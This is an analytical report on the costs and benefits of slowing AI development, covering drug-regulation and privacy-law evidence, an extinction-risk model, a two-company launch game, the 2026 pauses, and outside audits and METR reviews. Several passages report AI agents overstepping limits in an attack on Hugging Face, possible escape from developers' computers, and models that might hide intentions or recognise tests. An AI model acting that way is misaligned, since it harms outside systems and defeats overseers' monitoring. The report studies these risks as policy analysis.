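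In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer turns such arguments into a general rule. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless somebody makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm, and that society should deal with most problems as they arise. He puts the burden of proof on those who want to wait because he thinks governments that plan around the worst cases will prevent the best outcomes. He makes an exception for harms that are immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, so he disagrees with the Rio wording mostly about how much evidence should trigger the exception.

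Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, applied this view to AI in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They expect precaution to discourage both the invention and the use of AI, and so to harm economic growth, national competitiveness and social progress. Their "innovation principle" is milder than the one Kaivanto described. They argue that because most innovations benefit society and carry modest, reversible risks, governments should encourage them and add guardrails where necessary. This is a reasonable starting point for an ordinary product, but it offers little guidance on a model whose own tests have raised an alarm, since the alarm is a reason to think that the model is unlike most innovations.

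Caution also tends to cost small companies a larger share of their revenue than it costs large ones. Suppose a set of tests and reports costs $5 million a year. According to Kahn (2026), a Fortune editor, Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue in August, so the tests and reports would cost it less than 0.01% of its revenue. They would cost a start-up with $10 million in revenue half. Rules can exempt small companies, but a company just below the size limit then has a reason not to grow past it.

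*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that regulators designed their risk rules for older AI systems that did one job with large sets of data, and that those rules suit general-purpose models badly. It recommends regulating particular applications case by case instead. That would work for a chatbot that gives medical advice, but it would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were working on a test inside OpenAI and no application existed yet.

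Friedman's argument also changes when a company makes the decision. A regulator gains nothing from a successful launch and takes the blame for a disaster, whereas a developer earns revenue from a launch while much of the harm may fall on people who never bought anything from it. So a regulator may well be too slow to approve a model that its developer would release too soon.

### What drug approval cost

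AEI gives drug approval as an example of the precautionary principle, and economists have studied the costs of drug approval for half a century. Congress tightened the American rules in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Companies then had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe.

The economist Sam Peltzman measured the effect in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between market size and the number of new drugs to predict how many would have been introduced without the law, and he attributed nearly all of the shortfall to the law. He estimated that it hurt patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions would have.

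The obvious weakness of his method is that something else may have changed in the 1960s. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas therefore compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Regulation may thus have roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, a large effect but well short of the whole decline.

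A later reform sped up drug reviews without lowering the standard for approval. In 1992, Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs the agency approved in those years and later withdrew had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

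Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. A fixed launch date may similarly lead an AI developer to stop looking for problems. The developer can often shorten a delay without lowering its standard by paying for more testers and computing time.

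The right standard also depends on the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat asked what chance of approving a useless drug would do patients the least harm overall. The usual limit is 2.5%. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, they found that regulators should accept a chance of 24% to 28%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, they found that it should be 1.2% to 1.5%. The usual limit was therefore too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer, and a single standard for every use of a general-purpose model would probably also be too strict for some uses and too lax for others.

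The comparison with drugs fails for the gravest AI risks. A bad drug harms mainly the patients who take it, doctors can stop prescribing it, and nobody expects it to become more dangerous on its own. The drug studies are therefore good evidence about the harm done by withholding a medical assistant, but weak evidence about withholding a model that can hack into hospitals.

### Privacy law and a ban on ChatGPT

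The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits how companies collect and use personal data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared, and the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide to enter the market, the economists estimated that the law would eventually reduce both app use and the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third.

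The reasoning behind that large figure is the strongest form of the objection that caution slows innovation. Nobody can tell in advance which new apps will become popular, so halving the number of attempts removes some future successes. The same would be true of products built on general-purpose models.

Developers sell the same apps worldwide, so the study had no comparison group clearly unaffected by the law, and anything else that changed in 2018 could account for part of the fall. Most people would hardly miss many of the apps that vanished. The economists also measured only the law's costs, not the value of the privacy it protected.

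In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 websites used. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They mostly kept the largest ones, including Google and Facebook, so the law favoured large firms at first, and market concentration rose by 17%. By the end of 2018 the drop in suppliers and the rise in concentration had both faded overall, though not in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

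Fewer studies measure the effects of AI rules themselves. In April 2023, Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools that get around online blocks. Because people evaded the ban, it reduced output only briefly and gave little protection.

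Rules for general-purpose models are more recent, so economists have had little time to measure their effects. The EU's obligations for developers began to apply in August 2025 and California's law in January 2026. At least one affected company has not visibly slowed. According to WPXI, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Nobody knows how fast it would have moved without the rules. They mostly require reports and published policies, and a law that stopped training runs would slow developers more.

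### What an accident costs everyone else in the industry

Any estimate of how much caution slows a technology should also include the damage accidents do to it. Nuclear power is the usual example. After the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, American regulators approved no new reactor construction until 2012. The accident was only part of the reason. Rising costs had driven many American utilities away from nuclear power before 1979, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. But the accident also hurt nuclear companies with good safety records, because the public and regulators did not distinguish much between operators.

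The reaction to an accident can also do more damage than the accident. In 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors to melt down at Fukushima in Japan. Germany responded by closing eight of its 17 reactors and planning to close the rest by 2022. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that the phase-out cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly from deaths caused by pollution from the coal plants that replaced the reactors. Japan shut its own reactors, which made electricity more expensive, and people heated their homes less. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that the resulting deaths from cold outnumbered the deaths from the accident.

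Critics of precaution can fairly cite these studies, since officials shut the plants out of caution. But the shutdowns followed a disaster that better preparation, such as higher sea walls and backup generators on higher ground, would probably have prevented. Anyone who wants a technology to spread therefore has reason to support modest precautions early, before a frightened public demands severe ones. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* argues that major American AI safety legislation is unlikely before a major incident. If so, lawmakers will write the rules after one, when they are least likely to weigh the costs calmly.

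### Growth against the chance of extinction

Drug studies can compare lives saved with lives lost because both are common enough to count. Human extinction offers no such data, so the Stanford economist Charles Jones modeled the tradeoff between AI's benefits and that risk in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In the simplest version of the model, AI makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of use carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Society decides how many years to run AI before switching it off and keeping the gains.

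The benefit of running AI a little longer is the growth rate, *g*, times a year's consumption. The expected loss is the annual risk, *δ*, times the value of a year of life, *v*, which Jones also measures in years of consumption. Society should continue until *v* reaches *g*/*δ*, which is 10 in this case, because beyond that point the expected loss exceeds the benefit. Studies of what people will pay to reduce their risk of death suggest that *v* is about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because each extra purchase matters less to them while another year of life matters just as much.

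How fast well-being rises with consumption depends on risk aversion, which economists write as *γ*. If *γ* is 1, each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. The value of *γ* greatly affects the answer.

| Risk aversion (*γ*) | Years of using AI | Final consumption compared with today | Chance of extinction along the way |
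|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

Many economists think *γ* is 2 or more, and people with values that high would give up most of the growth to avoid most of the risk. They would still accept a chance of extinction above 2%, because the model places a finite value on their lives. Jones finds that they would accept considerably more risk if AI lengthened lives as well as making people richer. Extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer, but extra years of life do not, and they can be weighed directly against the years that extinction would destroy.

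The model's main simplification is that the annual risk never changes, so a pause achieves nothing. Advocates of slowing down think that time spent on safety would lower the risk. If it fell from 1% to 0.1% a year, with *γ* at 2, society would run AI for about 27 years and become 14 times as rich, and the total chance of extinction would fall to 2.6%. On those figures, the extra growth would cover the cost of the safety research.

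The same assumptions give a rough estimate of the loss from delay. For someone with 40 years to live whose consumption will grow by 10% a year once AI arrives, a one-year delay replaces a year at the highest level of consumption they would reach with another year at today's level. The loss is about 1.2% of the value of their remaining 40 years if *γ* is 1, and about 0.4% if it is 2. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by slightly more than 1.2 percentage points in the first case, or 0.4 in the second.

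That calculation leaves out the sick people whom AI might cure, who matter most to the innovation objection. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose, unrealistically, that AI would end all deaths on the day it arrived. About 0.75% of humanity would then die during each year of delay, but a one-year delay that lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point would still be expected to save more of the people now alive than it lost. The argument fails if the delay does not lower the risk, or lowers it by only a tenth of a point, and nobody can measure such a change. Those who want speed and those who want restraint therefore disagree mainly about how much developers would reduce the risk during a delay.

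### What one company loses by waiting

A company that waits also has to worry that its competitors may not. In a hypothetical case, two developers have similar models, each with a hidden fault, and each can launch now or spend three months removing it.

| Decision | Profit | Harm to outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both launch now | 50 each | 80 | 20 |
| One launches and one waits | 80 for the first, 20 for the second | 40 | 60 |
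| Both wait | 45 each | 0 | 90 |

A company that considers only its own profit does better by launching, whatever its competitor does. It earns 80 units instead of 45 if the competitor waits, and 50 instead of 20 if the competitor launches. Both therefore launch, which gives society the lowest total of the three outcomes. If only one company waits, it earns 30 units less than if both had launched, but society is 40 units better off. If both wait, each earns only 5 units less. So a company may be right that caution reduces its profit, even when caution benefits society overall.

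In these figures, each launch adds its own harm, which is realistic for accidents. An agent that escapes from one developer's computers does damage whether or not another developer's agents have escaped too. Misuse can be different, because if one model already gives attackers everything they need, the harm is 80 as soon as either company launches. The company that waits then loses 30 units without protecting anyone.

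Courts could change these incentives by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that AI companies face "significant liability if their models cause harm" and will invest in safety for that reason, according to Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*. He says that Meta delayed its Muse models over safety and security concerns without any public campaign. In the example, he would be right if each company expected to pay for all 40 units of harm from its launch. If the competitor launched, a company would then get 10 from launching and 20 from waiting. If the competitor waited, it would get 40 from launching and 45 from waiting. Both companies would therefore wait.

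If companies expect to pay for only half of the harm, though, both launch again. Waiting is the better choice in every case only if they expect to pay for at least about 88% of it. Victims of a cyberattack often cannot tell which model helped the attacker, and a company can lose no more than it owns. Liability is therefore a strong incentive where the harm is moderate and easy to trace, such as a wrong medical dose, but a weak one for catastrophes.

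### Safeguards that depend on competitors

In its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

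The clause makes sense for misuse, when attackers can switch to a competitor's model. It makes less sense for accidents, since a competitor's carelessness does not make OpenAI's agents safer. The promise to stay more protective than competitors also allows a large drop in protection. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attacks and a competitor's stopped 50%, OpenAI could let its own fall to 60% and still keep the promise. A third company with a similar clause could then cite OpenAI's weaker safeguards to justify weakening its own.

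In February 2026, Anthropic replaced a firm rule in its Responsible Scaling Policy with more flexible responses. Under the old rule, as Semafor describes it, the company would stop training if a model reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. One executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

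The 30-unit loss that the executive describes in the two-company example is real. A company that repeatedly accepts such losses may also fall so far behind that it loses its influence over everyone else. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed that Anthropic was right to admit the situation, but thought it had to face consequences for walking back its promises. He argued that the change would make later agreements among companies and governments harder. If both companies in the example agree to wait, each has to trust the other to keep its word even though launching would be worth 80 units instead of 45.

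### The pauses of 2026

Six months later, OpenAI faced the kind of threshold that Anthropic had dropped. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's framework required a pause, and Fortune (2026) noted that the company had never before paused any development over safety.

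The pause was limited. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the newest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller ones. It still released GPT-6 Astra in September. The pause mainly created engineering work and delayed research, and the public missed out on very little.

OpenAI's new safety monitoring is a lasting expense. The company estimated that it adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. If those models used a quarter of the company's computing power, monitoring would add 5% to the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for it, so investors bear the cost, at least at first. A competitor that skips the monitoring can use the same computing power to build a better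 model.

Other companies did not follow. Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which noted that neither company was stopping. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's decision with Meta's acceleration. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions, and that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

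The public did not learn of OpenAI's September pause until November. A pause that nobody hears about can still make a company safer, but it cannot reassure competitors that they can slow down too.

On November 30, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said that no incident or particular worry had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and had built more restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable kind, until its filters against misuse improve. For the first 14 days after training such a model, Anthropic's staff will not use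 it for research meant to make later models more capable.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial because American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes his phrase "costly delays". Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares, listed 11 days earlier, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's price has many causes, but the rise does not support the idea that markets always punish a company for slowing down. Customers who would have bought the next Claude model in spring can buy a competitor's model in the meantime, so the delay harms the public less than it harms Anthropic.

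Anthropic took these steps after dropping its promise to pause, which suggests that a company can be cautious without a binding rule. But according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei calls the steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end them if they become more expensive.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei explained his reasons in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he argued that developers should improve their models' abilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One reason was that AI had been helping to build its own successors, and the whole field had sped up sharply since about that summer. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He thought that a more capable group of agents with the same disregard for limits could do catastrophic damage, and that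 within 6 to 12 months such a group might control computers across the entire internet.

He also addressed what anyone would do with the extra time, a question that advocates of a pause had often avoided. In 2023, when an open letter called for a pause, he thought there was no good answer because models could not yet act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their dangers then was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave, and researchers can learn from them. He believed that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment, the work of making models act as people intend.

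His plan had three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and negotiation with authoritarian governments. He noted that competition law may prevent competitors from agreeing on some of these limits among themselves, so they would need government support. In the two-company example, the best outcome is for both to wait, but a private agreement to do so may be illegal.

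*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into principles for legislation. Governments would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. They would also impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and could block models that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. In September, Amodei had also considered capping the computing power for research. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that he now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer rather than merely for going slowly. A company with good safeguards would lose less time than a careless one, so competition would encourage caution instead of discouraging it as it usually does.

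Amodei still opposes a complete stop, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In the passage where he rejects a stop, he does not give evidence for that belief or say what would change it, and it is hard for outsiders to hold him to such a promise.

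### Why some critics want much more

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, welcomed the second essay but thought it fell well short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how long each measure would delay the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all office work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated office work |
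|---|---|---|
| Legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it kept to it throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland's group estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, partly because Anthropic's researchers would keep working during the delay. This is a median from the group's own model, with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. If it is roughly right, a delay can set a company back six weeks while putting off dangerous abilities by less than one. The estimate leaves out what 100 additional people working on safety might achieve during the delay, which is the purpose Amodei gave for it.

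Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Since the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, he thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary. His group favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If China refused, the group thinks American developers should resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

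Amodei's own figures make this objection harder to dismiss. He wants an extra year or two, but he puts the American lead over China at 6 to 12 months. He proposes lengthening the lead with stricter export controls on chips and seeking cooperation with China, so much of his plan depends on two governments. A six-week delay would use up much less time, between about 12% and 23% of the lead if Chinese developers kept moving at the same speed. They might slow down too, since some of them learn from American models and would have less to copy.

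Mowshowitz accepts Amodei's view that federal law should set a minimum standard and leave companies liable for harm. He doubts that risk assessments and audits would restrain a company determined to get around them. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every country, because Amodei's arguments about authoritarian states apply only to a pause that leaves some countries out.

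### The case for full speed

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, argues that AI development can be both fast and safe. He told CBS News that the United States should go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", but added that Nvidia would never deliver anything unsafe (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). He also put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, a few weeks after saying that companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

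Huang's argument doesn't depend on the zero, which is its weakest part. The rest is close to what cautious companies already do. He advises companies to run fast and to stop if a product seems out of control, as OpenAI did in August. Unlike Amodei, he thinks each company can judge this for itself and that market forces will punish those that judge badly. The two-company example shows that market forces fail to do this when the harm falls only on people other than the company and its customers.

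President Trump rejected a slowdown. He called the companies' warnings "a hoax", said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and argued that the United States could lose its lead over China if it added more guardrails. NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown* reports his view that the government already has enough criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Vice President JD Vance was milder and acknowledged that the risks need thought. Trump's government later signed an accord in which companies agreed to police themselves.

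David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, objected more sharply on X. If a company's unreleased models are frightening, he wrote, it should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected "regulatory capture", in which established companies seek rules that hold back newer ones, and pointed out that the companies also face lawsuits if their products enable a damaging attack. A company can pause alone without permission, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done, but it may need permission to agree on a joint pause, in which each company in the example loses 5 units instead of 30.

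Each side has money at stake. A cap on computing power would directly hurt Nvidia's sales, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his first essay. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race for the largest model may not be the best sales pitch, in which case slowing down would cost the leading companies less than they imply. These interests are a reason to ask everyone involved for evidence, but they do not show who is wrong about the risk.

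The argument about China has more force, because it does not depend on anyone's motives. Anthropic holds that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI. Whole societies would suffer if a delay gave China's government the first very powerful models, so this risk should count among the public harms of caution. But national competition cannot justify a release that is likely to do great harm at home, and a competitor gains more from stealing a model than from a delay in its release. Some of Anthropic's work during its delay makes its models harder to steal.

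China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's appeal by criticising "fearmongering", and the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, Alberto reported in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The two governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline does not commit either government to slow down, but it would let each learn sooner if the other's models got out of control.

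## Checking a developer's caution from outside

If two companies agree to slow down, each has to know whether the other is keeping its word. Customers and governments have the same problem when one company promises to be careful. They can't sit in on its launch meetings, so they have to rely on its documents, audits, evaluators who work inside it, and whatever the law makes it disclose.

Evidence of caution helps only if a careless company would find it hard to produce. Suppose an outsider thinks a developer is as likely to be careless as careful. If 90% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones publish a safety framework, seeing one raises the chance that the developer is careful from 50% to only 53%. If 60% of careful developers but only 10% of careless ones would let an independent team publish unfavourable findings without a veto, such an agreement raises the chance to 86%. These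 figures are invented, but an outsider can ask of any real evidence how much more likely a careful developer is to produce it than a careless one.

### Scoring the documents

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, they quoted any matching commitment in the developer's framework, gave it a percentage and explained the score. One criterion was having an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic got 75% because it described a similar position in detail, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, got 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it. The median for this criterion was 0%. The researchers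 then weighted the criteria and combined them into an overall score.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. On risk culture, eight of the 12 developers scored 10% or lower. Seven scored 0% for involving internal auditors, and all 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate.

A low score on risk culture means a developer wrote little about its culture, though the culture itself may be good. The researchers acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice, and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not its quality. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over faults that the company's framework did not track, so even someone who read the framework perfectly would have missed one of the clearest signs of caution the company gave in 2026.

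Developers can also raise their scores easily. A developer that copied the best commitment on each criterion from its competitors would score 54%, three times the median. The researchers reasonably take this as evidence that better frameworks are feasible. But a lawyer could copy those commitments in a few days without the developer changing how it tests or launches models.

Scoring is better at exposing promises so vague that an outsider can't tell when a company breaks them. Most developers wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", and they often left unclear who had the final say. Repeated scoring also reveals when a company weakens its commitments. The researchers found that some commitments had become weaker without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat if the company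 keeps no log of its changes.

### Auditing what companies do

An auditor can check the document against the company's records, computers and staff. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts with deep, secure access to private information verify developers' safety and security claims and measure their practices against standards. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine single models and whole companies, including how staff use models internally.

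The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify, in four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | What the audit involves | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, relying heavily on what the company provides | A baseline now for all leading developers |
| AAL-2 | More private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
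| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Auditors would work under standard terms, so that companies could not shop for a lenient one. Their conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed, since an update to a model can make an audit misleading within days. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

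An auditor can check what happened when caution meant giving something up, for instance whether managers upheld an engineer's decision to stop a run. The auditor could also survey the safety climate, which predicts injuries in other industries. Who picks the evidence largely determines what an audit misses. Suppose a developer made 200 decisions about training and release last year, and in ten of them managers overrode a safety objection without answering it. An auditor who picks 20 files at random has a 66% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If the company picks the files, the chance may be zero. The dates OpenAI chose for the Hugging Face review similarly excluded the warnings its staff had received.

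A company can also pass an audit without becoming safer if it asks the auditor a narrow question. An auditor might correctly confirm that staff ran every test on a list, even if nobody had checked whether those tests were adequate.

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's Hugging Face investigation, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on existing tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. She wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can argue over it and develop standards.

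Brundage and colleagues reply in effect that publication isn't enough, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many details secret and outsiders need expertise to interpret them. Whether an audit or publication works better depends on the question. Security specialists know how to test whether a thief could copy a model's weights, and publishing the details would help the thief, so an audit works well there. No one yet knows how to certify that a model is not hiding its intentions, so an auditor's private verdict on that is worth much less than evidence others can examine.

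### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of models automating AI research. METR published that verdict alongside an updated one that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make. Without a reviewer, the public would probably have seen only the improved version of the report.

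The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives an eight-claim argument about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It claims only that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes.

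METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

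A model may be low-risk only because its capabilities are limited, and later models will be more capable. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to be capable of causing one, to be misaligned and to get past the safeguards. If the chances are 1%, 50% and 50%, the overall risk is 0.25%. If a successor has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk is 12.5%. A reviewer could honestly describe the first model as low-risk even if the company had a poor safety culture. An outsider who reads that a model is low-risk should therefore check why, and whether the reason would still hold for the next model.

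Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who scored only the published document would therefore have rated the monitoring too generously. But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks.

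In November, METR had more access but could publish less of its evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models, its own estimates of progress and interviews with its researchers. METR could publish its main conclusions, including that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR disclosed the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

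Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that revealing them would show other developers how to go faster. The safety argument is serious, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and readers cannot tell how much each reason influenced a particular redaction.

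On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected of future models. Anthropic had already promised its own analysis, so the timing doesn't show that METR changed Anthropic's mind. But investors and the public could compare the company's account with an outside reviewer's.

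### Evaluators inside the company

METR has also had a team of evaluators embedded at Anthropic since October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

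Embedded evaluators can see things that a developer would leave out of a risk report, perhaps unintentionally. They can notice how a meeting changes when somebody mentions a launch date, whether a tester's warning gets an answer, and which safety tasks managers keep postponing. Embedding evaluators comes closer than the other methods to observing a safety culture directly.

Outside evaluators are only partly independent. Anthropic holds that they should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute these without revealing the hidden text. But Anthropic chose METR, and no law obliges it to continue the arrangement, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.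 CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

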